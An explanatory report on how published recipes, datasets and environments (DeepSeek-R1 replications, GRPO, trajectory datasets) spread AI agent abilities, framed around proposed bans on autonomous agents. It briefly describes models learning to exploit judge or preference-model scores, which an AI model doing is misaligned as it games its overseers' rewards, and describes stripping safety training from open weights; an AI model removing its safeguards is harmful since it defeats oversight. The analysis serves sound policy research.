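# How published AI training methods, datasets and environments spread agent abilities without model weights

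## What can spread when a model's weights do not?

AI policy researchers use *diffusion* to mean the spread of an ability from the developer who first built it to other people. The most direct route is a copy of the model's *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model scores well on some task. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it by training it further. Developers release the weights of some models (*open-weight* models), and for a few they also publish the training data, code and recipe (*fully open* models). They keep the weights of many of the strongest models private and sell access to the models' answers.

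Outsiders can train models with some of the same abilities as an existing model without access to its weights. They can use a technical report on how the model was trained, if the developer publishes one, along with datasets and practice tasks published by researchers and model outputs recorded by paying customers. This report is about the abilities of *agents*, which are models that pursue a task over many steps and choose each action themselves, with little human supervision. Several researchers want governments to ban general-purpose agents and allow AI only as a tool. Whether such a ban could work by controlling weights alone depends on how much these abilities can spread in other ways.

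### The tool-only regime

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sets out one detailed plan of this sort in *Keep the Future Human*. He sees the danger in AI that combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Tool AI is any AI that lacks at least one of these. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly competent but narrow. A question-answering system can be both general and intelligent and still be tool AI, as long as it only answers questions.

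Some of the rules that would enforce this limit computing. *Keep the Future Human*, in its chapter *How to not build AGI*, proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) on the total computation used to train any model, and a second cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running it. Below the caps, developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if no one proved fault. The appendices add licensing tiers. A system strong in two properties would need registration, a safety case and independent audits before deployment. One strong in all three would need a national authority's approval before training, and later a guarantee of bounded risk and an off-switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre's plan prohibits outright only models above the caps, so it discourages general autonomous agents more than it bans them.

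The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came closer to proposing a ban in *AI Scientists*, a post of May 2023. He wrote that his argument suggests a policy that forbids powerful autonomous systems able to act in the world unless someone has proven them safe, but leaves room for "AI Scientists" that produce theories and take no actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio was still pursuing the plan in January 2026 at LawZero, an organisation he helped to create. The term *tool-only regime* covers rules like these, which allow narrow or non-autonomous AI systems and forbid general autonomous agents.

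The hard part of any such rule is defining "non-autonomous". Aguirre would exempt the developer of a "passive" system from strict liability only if the system stays passive "even under modest modification", and he counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it so. The bill that the American legislators Sanders and Casar summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026 uses similar wording. It targets superintelligence and would leave many agents legal, but it also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

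Tests like these make a model's legal status depend on what other people know how to do to it. A broad, expert model that only answers questions is strong in two properties, so it falls in Aguirre's middle tier. If somebody publishes a cheap and reliable way of training such models to act alone, people can easily make that model autonomous, and it then belongs in the stricter tier even though its weights have not changed. Aguirre partly acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote to the chapter *Engineering the future* of Keep the Future Human, where he grants that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous.

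Aguirre would control hardware first, which is scarce and countable. He turns next to weights because anyone who copies them avoids the cost of training, copying costs almost nothing, copies can't be recalled, and safeguards can be removed. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio describes two ways to remove them. A user can delete the code that imposes the safety conditions, or train the model a little further until it loses some of its safety training. Aguirre therefore opposes any exemption for open-weight models and tells regulators to assume that users will strip every guardrail they can. He also wants strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, similar to those on the details of nuclear and explosive technology. Those restrictions cover information as well as objects, but Aguirre writes about releasing powerful systems and says nothing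 definite about papers or data.

### From raw text to an agent

Training goes in stages, and an outsider has to repeat every stage whose product nobody will hand over.

In *pretraining*, the model works through a huge corpus of text and code and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. It produces a *base model*, which has absorbed a lot about the world but does little except continue a text.

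*Post-training* covers all the later stages, which turn the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies the same penalty to a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, so that the model learns to imitate them. When the examples are records of an agent at work, developers usually count the penalty only on what the agent wrote and include the file contents and error messages it received as context.

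*Reinforcement learning* (RL) does not need example answers. The model attempts a task several times, a rule scores each attempt, and the update makes the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt has the weight $r - \bar{r}$, its own score minus the group's average score. RL can find solutions that nobody wrote down. But if the model fails at every attempt, every score equals the average, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing. RL with a pass-or-fail score strengthens an ability that the model already shows occasionally, so what outsiders can achieve with a recipe depends largely on the quality of their starting model.

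*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Developers can use it to copy a rival's model, but they also use it on their own. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the order of the training stages has changed. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, in three stages: SFT on human demonstrations, then a "reward model" fitted to human comparisons of answers, then RL against that reward model. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, relied mainly on large-scale RL on checkable problems. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists for mathematics, code or agent work and then distilling them into a single general model. MiMo Flash v2 used about six such teachers and Nemotron 3 Ultra more than ten. Lambert and Timbers attribute the change to cost and to conflict between subjects, since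 a single RL run on mixed subjects improves some abilities while weakening others. They also list strong 2026 models trained without distilling from specialists.

Outsiders generally can't use this in-house distillation method on a closed model. The student writes an attempt, and training pulls its probabilities at each token towards those that the relevant teacher assigns at the same point. This requires the teacher's full list of probabilities at every token. A customer of a closed model generally sees only the finished text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates, and so must use SFT on the teacher's answers instead.

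### The ingredients

A *recipe* is the ordered steps, data mixture, settings and code by which a developer trained a model. It is only one of eight things that go into an agent. In the order in which a builder needs them, they are:

| Ingredient | What it is | How an outsider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The text and code for pretraining | Download, where someone has published it |
| Base model | The weights after pretraining | Download, if the model is open-weight |
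| Recipe | Steps, data mixture, settings, code | Technical reports and public code, often incomplete |
| Environments | Tasks, each with the software world it happens in and a rule that scores the attempt | Download or own construction |
| Trajectories | Full records of an agent's actions and observations, one per task | Download, or recording a stronger model at work |
| Infrastructure | Software that runs many attempts in parallel and feeds the results back into training | Public code plus own engineering |
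| Computing | Chips and the time to run them | Rent or purchase |
| Skill | *Tacit knowledge*: what people learn by practice and do not, or cannot, write down in full | Hiring or practice |

Computing and skill are the only two items in the table that can't be shared as files. The other six are at least partly information, and the giver loses nothing by sharing a copy. A rule against releasing weights covers only one row of the table, the base model, along with the finished agent. Aguirre's caps apply to the computing row.

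### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a user of a small public software library for handling dates reports that the function for adding one year to a date crashes when the date is 29 February. Someone can turn this bug report into an environment by packaging it with a copy of the library from before the repair and a set of tests that a correct repair must pass. Some of the tests fail at first and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and should keep passing, which catches a repair that breaks something else.

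A base model only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The *harness* is the program that connects it to tools and runs it step by step. The harness gives the model the bug report and a list of permitted commands. The model writes intermediate reasoning (a *reasoning trace*) and then a command, such as a search for the function's name. The harness executes the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. It opens the file, finds the line that increases the year without changing the day, edits it, and runs the library's tests. One fails because the new code moves every date in February to the 28th. The model corrects the condition, runs the tests again and signals that it has finished. The environment then runs its own tests, which may have been hidden from the model, and returns 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise.

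The base model learned the programming language and the rule about leap years from the corpus, and holds both in its weights. The recipe, trajectories and environments taught it to look before editing and to test before stopping, and the infrastructure may have run the task on sixteen machines at once. If four of the sixteen attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. In the simple version of RL, each success then has weight 0.75 and each failure has weight −0.25, so the next update makes whatever the four successes did differently more likely. If the four successful trajectories are published as a dataset, someone else can use them a year later to train another model by SFT without running the environment.

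The example also shows how small the difference between a tool and an agent can be. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to limit agency: narrow a system's knowledge to one domain, restrict its actions, or shorten its planning horizon. An outsider who has the weights can remove the limit on actions with an afternoon's work on the harness. Lengthening the planning horizon takes further training on long tasks, which public environments and trajectories are meant to support. Widening the knowledge is probably the most expensive, because it requires something closer to pretraining. Bengio makes the same point about his own design in his 2023 post. He describes a second network that learns from the AI Scientist and answers questions, and notes that it can direct actions in the world if the question includes a goal and a stream of sensor readings.

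### Three starting positions

How much an outsider can achieve with published material depends on what that person already holds, and three cases need to stay apart.

Anyone with an open base model already has the result of pretraining, the most expensive stage. They still have to do post-training, but the recipes, environments and trajectories for it may all be public. They can often produce an agent for a small fraction of the original cost, and no one can withdraw the base model once it is released.

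A customer of a closed model receives only its answers. With their own harness, they can run an agent immediately, but the model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider can set conditions, monitor use and cut off access. Arrangements like this, in which people use or study something without receiving it, are called *structured access*. To keep the ability, the customer has to record answers and trajectories and train another model on them. If that other model is an open base model, as is common, the result depends on both the closed model's answers and someone else's pretraining.

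A builder starting from scratch has neither, and must assemble a corpus and pretrain a model. Some groups have done this with public data and code, but it costs far more than post-training.

Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a fine-tuned model's total includes the computing used for its base model, and a distilled model's total includes the computing used for its teacher. If a base model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and an outsider adds 10^23 by fine-tuning, the total is 5.01 × 10^25, which is above his threshold for reporting. But the count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input, and it leaves out trial models that a human judged and discarded. On that wording, a builder who learns from a published report which of a hundred experiments worked doesn't have to count any of the computing those experiments used. Such published knowledge raises *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability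 that a given amount of computing produces. Aguirre allows for this effect only in general terms, by saying that regulators may have to lower the cap as algorithms improve.

Most published agent results come from teams that start with an open base model. Typically, a team downloads one, applies a training recipe, and reports an agent that comes near some stronger system on a test of software repair or web browsing. Such results are good evidence that an outsider can do without the finished agent's weights, but not that an outsider can do without any weights, because the team started with a model that cost someone else several million dollars or more to pretrain. A ban on releasing finished agents would barely affect these teams, while a ban on releasing any capable weights would deny them future base models but not the ones they had already downloaded.

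## How much of DeepSeek-R1 could others rebuild from its published report?

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and outsiders began trying to rebuild it almost at once. They could download the weights of R1 and its base model, read DeepSeek's report on the training, and train other models on R1's answers, which its licence allowed. DeepSeek did not release the training data, so they had to find their own questions. They also had to assemble their own software.

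The R1 report exists in two versions. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025), posted the day after the release, Nathan Lambert complained that the preprint gave data counts for only one stage and was vague about the reward scales and the infrastructure. The revised version, which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review, filled many of these gaps. The teams that rebuilt parts of R1 early in 2025 worked from the less detailed preprint, so their results are a fairly strict test of how much others can reproduce from a published recipe.

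### Reinforcement learning without examples

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe R1-Zero, which they trained by RL alone. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (weights), 37 billion of them active for any one token. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. A short prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Each attempt earned one point for a correct final answer and one for the required format, and the quality of the reasoning did not affect the score. They used fixed rules to check each attempt, comparing the answer with a reference or running submitted code against test cases. They avoided using another model as the judge because a model trained by RL tends to learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

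The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question $G$ times. As in the simple version of RL, each answer's weight is its score $r_i$ minus the group's average, but here the difference is also divided by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

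Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. Without the format point, the scores are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The total push towards the correct answers (2 × 1.73) equals the total push away from the wrong ones (6 × 0.58).

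Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A correct answer's advantage would be about +2.65 if it were the only correct one of the eight, but only +0.38 if seven were correct.

The update then changes the weights to increase this quantity:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big]$$

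Here $\rho_i$ is the probability the updated model gives answer $i$, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1, and raising it for a correct answer increases the total. The clip removes further gain once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, so that one lucky answer can't change the model too much in a single round. The last term, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.001, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

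The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model, usually about as large as the first, which learns to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. GRPO calculates the baseline from the group's scores, so it saves the memory and computing that the second model would need.

DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in all. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it checked and revised its own work more often, though nobody had shown it examples of either.

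### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, wrote text that was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek fixed these problems with four more training stages, starting again from the base model.

The first was a small SFT set called the "cold start". The team collected a few thousand varied questions, had R1-Zero answer each several times, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.

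After SFT on this set, DeepSeek trained the model with RL on questions with checkable answers, much as it had for R1-Zero but with an extra reward for staying in the language of the question. It then used the improved model to write a far larger training set of about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered for correctness, and 200,000 others such as writing and translation. It fine-tuned the base model on these 800,000 examples and finished with a shorter round of RL that added scores from models that predict human preferences. DeepSeek used those scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model learned to get higher preference scores while its programming got worse.

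Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage:

| Stage just completed | AIME 2024 (%) | Following format instructions, IF-Eval (%) | Competitive programming, Codeforces rating | Repairing real software, SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone (R1-Zero) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 1444 | 43.2 |
| SFT on the cold-start set | 59.0 | 71.7 | 1534 | 39.6 |
| RL on checkable questions | 74.0 | 72.0 | 1687 | 44.6 |
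| SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 1746 | 45.6 |
| RL with preference scores added (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 2029 | 49.2 |

Four further training stages raised the AIME score by less than two points over RL alone. They mostly made the model's answers easier to read, and made the model easier to direct and better at programming. Training on the cold-start set lowered the AIME score by almost 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the set's small size, and the next round of RL recovered most of the loss. Someone who wants only the mathematical ability mostly needs the method used for R1-Zero.

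The whole post-training sequence was cheap by the standards of the field. R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, and all stages together took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with other chips, and the base model, which cost the company about $6 million, as Elizabeth Gibney reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Computing for post-training was therefore roughly a twentieth of the combined cost of post-training and the base model.

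DeepSeek then passed the ability on to six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning each on the same 800,000 examples. This worked much better than repeating the RL on a small model. The appendix to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a study of distillation, compares the two methods using DeepSeek's numbers. The distilled model averaged 71.55 across several tests, and its RL-only counterpart averaged 58.45. The French company Mistral found a much smaller gap with a 24-billion-parameter model, which scored 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with RL alone. The size of the advantage seems to depend a good deal on the details. Small models apparently learn more from a strong model's worked solutions than from their own trial and error, so R1's answers are at least as useful to outsiders as the description of how it learned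 to write them.

### What outsiders rebuilt

Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, started a project called Open-R1 to reproduce it in three steps. The project would first reproduce the distilled models by collecting reasoning traces from R1, then reproduce the RL-only training of R1-Zero, and finally take a base model through the full sequence of stages. In May 2025 it released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a dataset of 350,000 checked R1 traces in mathematics, programming and science, and declared the first step complete. It used this dataset to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen base that DeepSeek had used, and the resulting model scored close to DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

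Open-R1 had not declared the other two steps complete. The finished step is the one that relies on R1, since its traces came from running R1's downloadable weights. Open-R1 therefore showed that outsiders could copy the ability from a published model, which is a weaker result than recreating it from a published method. Much of the later work on open reasoning data, such as OpenThoughts, used the same approach with other teacher models.

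Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the method in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model on which DeepSeek had tried RL alone, and beat DeepSeek's version on the AIME, a second mathematics test and a set of graduate-level science questions. They used a tenth of the training steps, but the number of answers per step can vary, so this doesn't show that the run cost a tenth as much. Their method was also simpler than DeepSeek's. They used plain PPO, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

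Hu and colleagues beat the weaker of DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models, which had lost clearly to the distilled one and was far smaller than R1. They rebuilt the learning process at a scale that a modest research group can afford, and released everything they used, including code, settings, data and weights. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert calls this the first public dataset and code for RL of this kind on a base model, and reports that the dataset had grown to 129,000 problems by the end of March 2025. DeepSeek's revised report lists only 26,000 mathematics questions in its own RL data, so for training problems at least, DeepSeek's secrecy stopped mattering within about ten weeks of R1's release.

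Guo and colleagues' appendix helps explain why PPO was good enough. PPO has a setting, usually called λ, that controls how it spreads credit for the final score over the steps of an answer. In DeepSeek's tests, PPO did much worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, the usual default, but nearly as well when it was 1.0, the value Hu and colleagues chose. A team that kept the default might have concluded that the recipe did not work.

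TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues in Berkeley, was a much smaller replication, also from January 2025. They applied RL alone to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model, mainly on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, and they put the cost at under $30. This is good evidence that the method works cheaply on a narrow task, but it doesn't show whether $30 can buy any general reasoning ability.

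Later, in *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri took a tiny model through a complete post-training sequence. Siri worked alone and finished within weeks on a single machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The recipe came mainly from SmolLM3, an open model by Hugging Face, and the RL stage used about 200,000 mathematics problems that Open-R1 had processed. The paper's introduction says the base model was the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but the experiment description, results discussion and reference list all point to the 1-billion version.

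The gains were uneven. On GSM8K, a test of primary-school word problems, accuracy rose from about 2% for the base model to 34% after extra training on reasoning text, stayed near 37% through SFT and preference training, and then reached 72% after RL. The RL stage took longer than the other three combined. On the graduate-level science questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%, the model began at about 23% and ended at 27%. R1 scores 71.5% on the same questions. The order of the stages carried over to a model hundreds of times smaller than R1, and RL improved arithmetic roughly as DeepSeek said it would, but it could not supply scientific knowledge that the base model lacked.

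In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues at Ant Group, Renmin University and Tsinghua University published *Ring-Zero*, the largest test of the method outside DeepSeek. They applied RL alone to a base model with a trillion parameters, using 320 of Nvidia's newer H200 chips. After the first stage, their model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, against R1-Zero's 77.9%. The 2024 contest had been on the web for years by then, so the model's 84.2% on the 2026 contest is probably the safer figure. A later stage raised the 2026 score to 92.5%.

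Part of the improvement must come from a larger and newer base model, but the method clearly still worked at this size. The published description alone was not enough to make it work. Tang and colleagues, like most teams, used one program to generate answers and another to compute the updates, and the two gave slightly different probabilities for the same text because they round numbers differently. In their tests on a smaller model, the standard way of computing the ratio $\rho$ made training collapse within about 800 steps. Training stayed stable once they took the numerator from the program that computes the updates. They also found that removing the penalty for drift made the scores crash, although Hu and colleagues had dropped the same penalty and done well. Which details matter evidently depends on the size of the model and the variant of the algorithm, and teams often learn this only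 when a run fails.

Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 traces from their own model. It scored 78.4, against 72.6 for the DeepSeek model distilled from 800,000 R1 traces. The comparison warrants some caution because they tested their own traces. If the result holds, each open rebuild can produce better training data than the one before.

### Peer review and the question of OpenAI's outputs

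Gibney described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, the DeepSeek team toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. The published paper still includes an "aha moment", in which the model stops to reconsider a step, but warns that such vivid reasoning mostly reflects choices DeepSeek made and should not be taken for human-like intelligence. This version also made the cost figures public for the first time.

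The exchange with referees that matters most for diffusion was about whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 the press had reported that OpenAI's researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs, an early American allegation of this kind against the company. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the base model had learned from the web and so had taken in whatever AI-written text was there. *DeepSeek-R1* says in its appendix that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly, and that nobody included such text on purpose.

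Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Gibney that this rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, who refereed the paper and works at Hugging Face, the company behind Open-R1, said he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

That argument shows that DeepSeek could have done without the examples, but not that it did. It also depends on the base model in a way that replication can't easily test. DeepSeek says RL worked because V3-Base had been trained on a large amount of mathematics, code and reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. In January 2025, Lambert had likewise doubted in Interconnects that the method would work on older base models whose training text held no worked instructions. He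 later wrote that, according to several sources, RL for reasoning only became practical with base models from about 2024 onwards. If part of what changed was the amount of AI-written reasoning on the web, some ability had passed from closed models into open ones before anybody ran the recipe, and every replication that starts from a recent base model benefits from it.

The R1 report was very useful to its readers because strong open base models already existed in January 2025. It would probably have been much less useful three years earlier.

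### How the recipe had changed by 2026

In January 2025, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as the 79.2% of OpenAI's o1. By July 2026, the strongest commercial models in Tang and colleagues' comparison scored between 95% and 98% on that year's contest. Tang and colleagues' own trillion-parameter model came fairly close to those scores, but on a harder set of olympiad questions it scored 72.7% against 91.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By then the open version of the recipe had gone well past R1 but was still behind the best closed models.

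Several changes since R1 fix weaknesses in the training loop itself. Many teams now test their questions beforehand and keep those that the model answers correctly between about 20% and 80% of the time, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. If the model solves a question 2% of the time and writes 16 answers, all 16 fail in about 72% of groups ($0.98^{16}$). At a success rate of 20%, the figure falls below 3%. Other published fixes deal with the rounding mismatch that troubled Tang and colleagues, and with the large share of computing that goes into writing answers rather than learning from them.

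The larger change is in how the stages fit together. DeepSeek's own models show the progression, as Lambert and Timbers trace it. For V3.2, in December 2025, the company trained six specialist models by RL, fine-tuned one model on their traces, and finished with a single GRPO run on mixed subjects. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and merged them by the token-by-token distillation that Xiaomi had introduced with its MiMo Flash v2 model. Researchers call it multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and training reduces this quantity over each answer that the student writes:

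$$\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_{student}(\cdot \mid \text{text so far}) \,\|\, \pi_{teacher}(\cdot \mid \text{text so far})\big)$$

GRPO gives an answer of several thousand tokens a single score, and the update spreads that score over all the tokens. A student model trained by a teacher gets a correction for every token, so it learns more from each answer. Lambert notes that Xiaomi's student matched its strongest teacher in every subject.

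Outsiders can use this method with open-weight teachers or with specialists they have trained themselves. Each specialist still comes from SFT followed by RL, so teams repeat the R1 recipe for each subject as part of the method. Some developers have stayed closer to the original recipe. The June 2026 model MAI-Thinking-1 came from three specialist RL runs, SFT on the resulting traces, and a final RL run, which is close to the sequence DeepSeek published seventeen months earlier.

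R1 was barely an agent. It could not use tools such as search engines, and it repaired real software only a little better than DeepSeek's ordinary assistant, scoring 49.2% against 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Guo and colleagues had not applied RL to software engineering on a large scale because checking each attempt took too long. They also thought it would not be hard to build RL environments for tool use, and later recipes supported this view. DeepSeek's V3.2 reasons while it uses tools, and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model released in February 2026, went through a separate RL stage for agent work. For mathematics, outsiders needed little data beyond a list of questions with known answers, but to train an agent they also need software environments for it to practise in and records of other agents at work.

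## What do public datasets of reasoning traces and agent trajectories add?

RL does little for a model that almost never succeeds, and many open models fail nearly every long task at first. Developers therefore usually start by training the model to imitate a stronger agent. Several research groups have published the recordings of stronger agents needed for this training, along with the code used to produce the recordings.

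### Making a trajectory dataset

A developer collects tasks, has a teacher model attempt each one inside a harness, discards some of the recordings, and fine-tunes a student model on the rest. In software repair, a shortage of tasks used to limit this process. SWE-bench, the standard test, uses real bug reports from 12 popular Python projects, and its Verified version keeps 500 that human annotators confirmed as solvable. Making more tasks this way requires installing many old versions of each project, and few bug reports come with usable tests.

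Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the procedure. They installed one recent version of each of 128 Python projects, leaving out the 12 in SWE-bench, and then broke the code on purpose. They made bugs by having a language model rewrite a function, by using a program to delete a condition or swap an operator, or by undoing an old improvement. They kept the changes that made at least one of the project's own tests fail, and a language model then wrote a matching bug report. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work.

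The teacher, Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 17,906 attempts and solved the task in 36% of them. Yang and colleagues kept only successes, and no more than three per task, because too many easy successes made the student worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, removed the need for tests. They gave the teacher a randomly chosen function and a vague hint that it had one of 51 kinds of problem. The teacher explored the project and changed something, often tidying the code rather than repairing it. It then wrote a description of the change and, in a fresh session, tried to make the same change from the description alone. The check on the second attempt is simple:

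$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

$P_1$ is the set of lines changed in the first session, and $P_2$ is the set changed in the second. If the first session changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, $r$ is 0.6. The procedure works on any codebase, including private company code that has no tests. Shen and colleagues ran it on 121 codebases with two open-weight teachers, GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, and released more than 200,000 trajectories. Three researchers with 32 GPUs (the chips used for training) did most of the work.

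In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) set out to train an agent to do general work by typing commands. They targeted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hand-written tasks such as compiling a program, configuring a server or training a small model. They recast 226,313 existing mathematics and programming questions as terminal tasks, and had DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, invent new tasks by combining three to five skills from a list. DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted all the tasks. The invented tasks shared nine prepared software environments, which made the data much cheaper to produce than building one for each task. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the resulting data produced Nemotron-Terminal-32B and raised the model's Terminal-Bench score from 3.4% to 27.4%.

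Large developers also make this kind of data for themselves. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the American company Nvidia on its own large model, describes training the model partly on a large set of synthetic terminal trajectories. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, again wrote some of the tasks.

### Why imitation works without the teacher's weights

Let $T(x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes text $x$ in a given situation, and $S(x)$ the probability that the student does. SFT reduces the student's average penalty on text that the teacher wrote, and that average splits into two parts:

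$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\big[-\log S(x)\big] = H(T) + D_{KL}(T \,\|\, S)$$

$H(T)$ measures how varied the teacher's own output is, and training the student can't change it. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. Lowering the penalty therefore moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, even though the trainer sees only samples of text. If the teacher reopens the file after a failed test in 80% of its recordings, the student's penalty is lowest when it does the same with 80% probability.

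The formula holds on average over everything the teacher might write, but a real dataset is a limited sample. The formula also doesn't cover situations the teacher never encountered. A student makes mistakes that a strong teacher wouldn't, and then has no example of how to recover. This may be why recordings of failure are useful. When Pi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all their synthetic trajectories, it scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 5.1% when they kept only the successful ones. The filter also cut the data from 264,207 examples to 83,448, which probably explains some of the difference.

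Shen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using equal numbers of examples, up to 7,400. Trajectories with $r = 0$, where the second attempt reproduced nothing of the first, trained the student as well as perfect matches did. Their explanation is that the student mostly learns a way of working, and even a wrong repair shows how to read a request, find the right part of a project and turn an intention into an edit.

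A student model trained on these traces learns little that it didn't already know. Pi and colleagues' largest student went from 5% to 32% on Terminal-Bench's software engineering tasks but scored zero on the four mathematics tasks and the seven scientific computing tasks. Those are very few tasks, but the pattern fits Siri's result from running the R1 recipe on a very small model, which learned arithmetic and almost no science.

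The teacher's performance also roughly limits the student's. With the same context size (32,000 tokens), Shen and colleagues' student scored 46.6% on SWE-bench Verified when its teacher scored 50.5%, and 49.5% when its teacher scored 60.8%. The exception was a student trained on 8,000 trajectories from a single codebase, the web framework Django, at a cost of about $1,300. It matched its teacher on Django tasks, scoring 52.2% against the teacher's 51.2%.

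Reasoning traces don't teach a model to work as an agent. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) studied how to build datasets of written reasoning, and some of its findings also apply to agents, including the importance of choosing the right questions and teacher model. But models trained on reasoning data did poorly as agents. OpenThinker3-7B, a model from that project, later averaged 0.6% across seven tests of agent work, and the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 0.5%. An outsider who wants to train an agent therefore needs recordings of an agent acting, however good the available reasoning data may be.

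### OpenThoughts-Agent: which choices matter

Published trajectory datasets had mostly been built for one benchmark each, and little was publicly known about how to build one for agents in general. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) released the successor to OpenThoughts in June 2026 and tried to fill that gap with more than 100 controlled experiments. They divided dataset construction into six stages: finding sources of tasks, mixing the sources, rewriting the tasks, filtering them, choosing a teacher, and filtering the trajectories.

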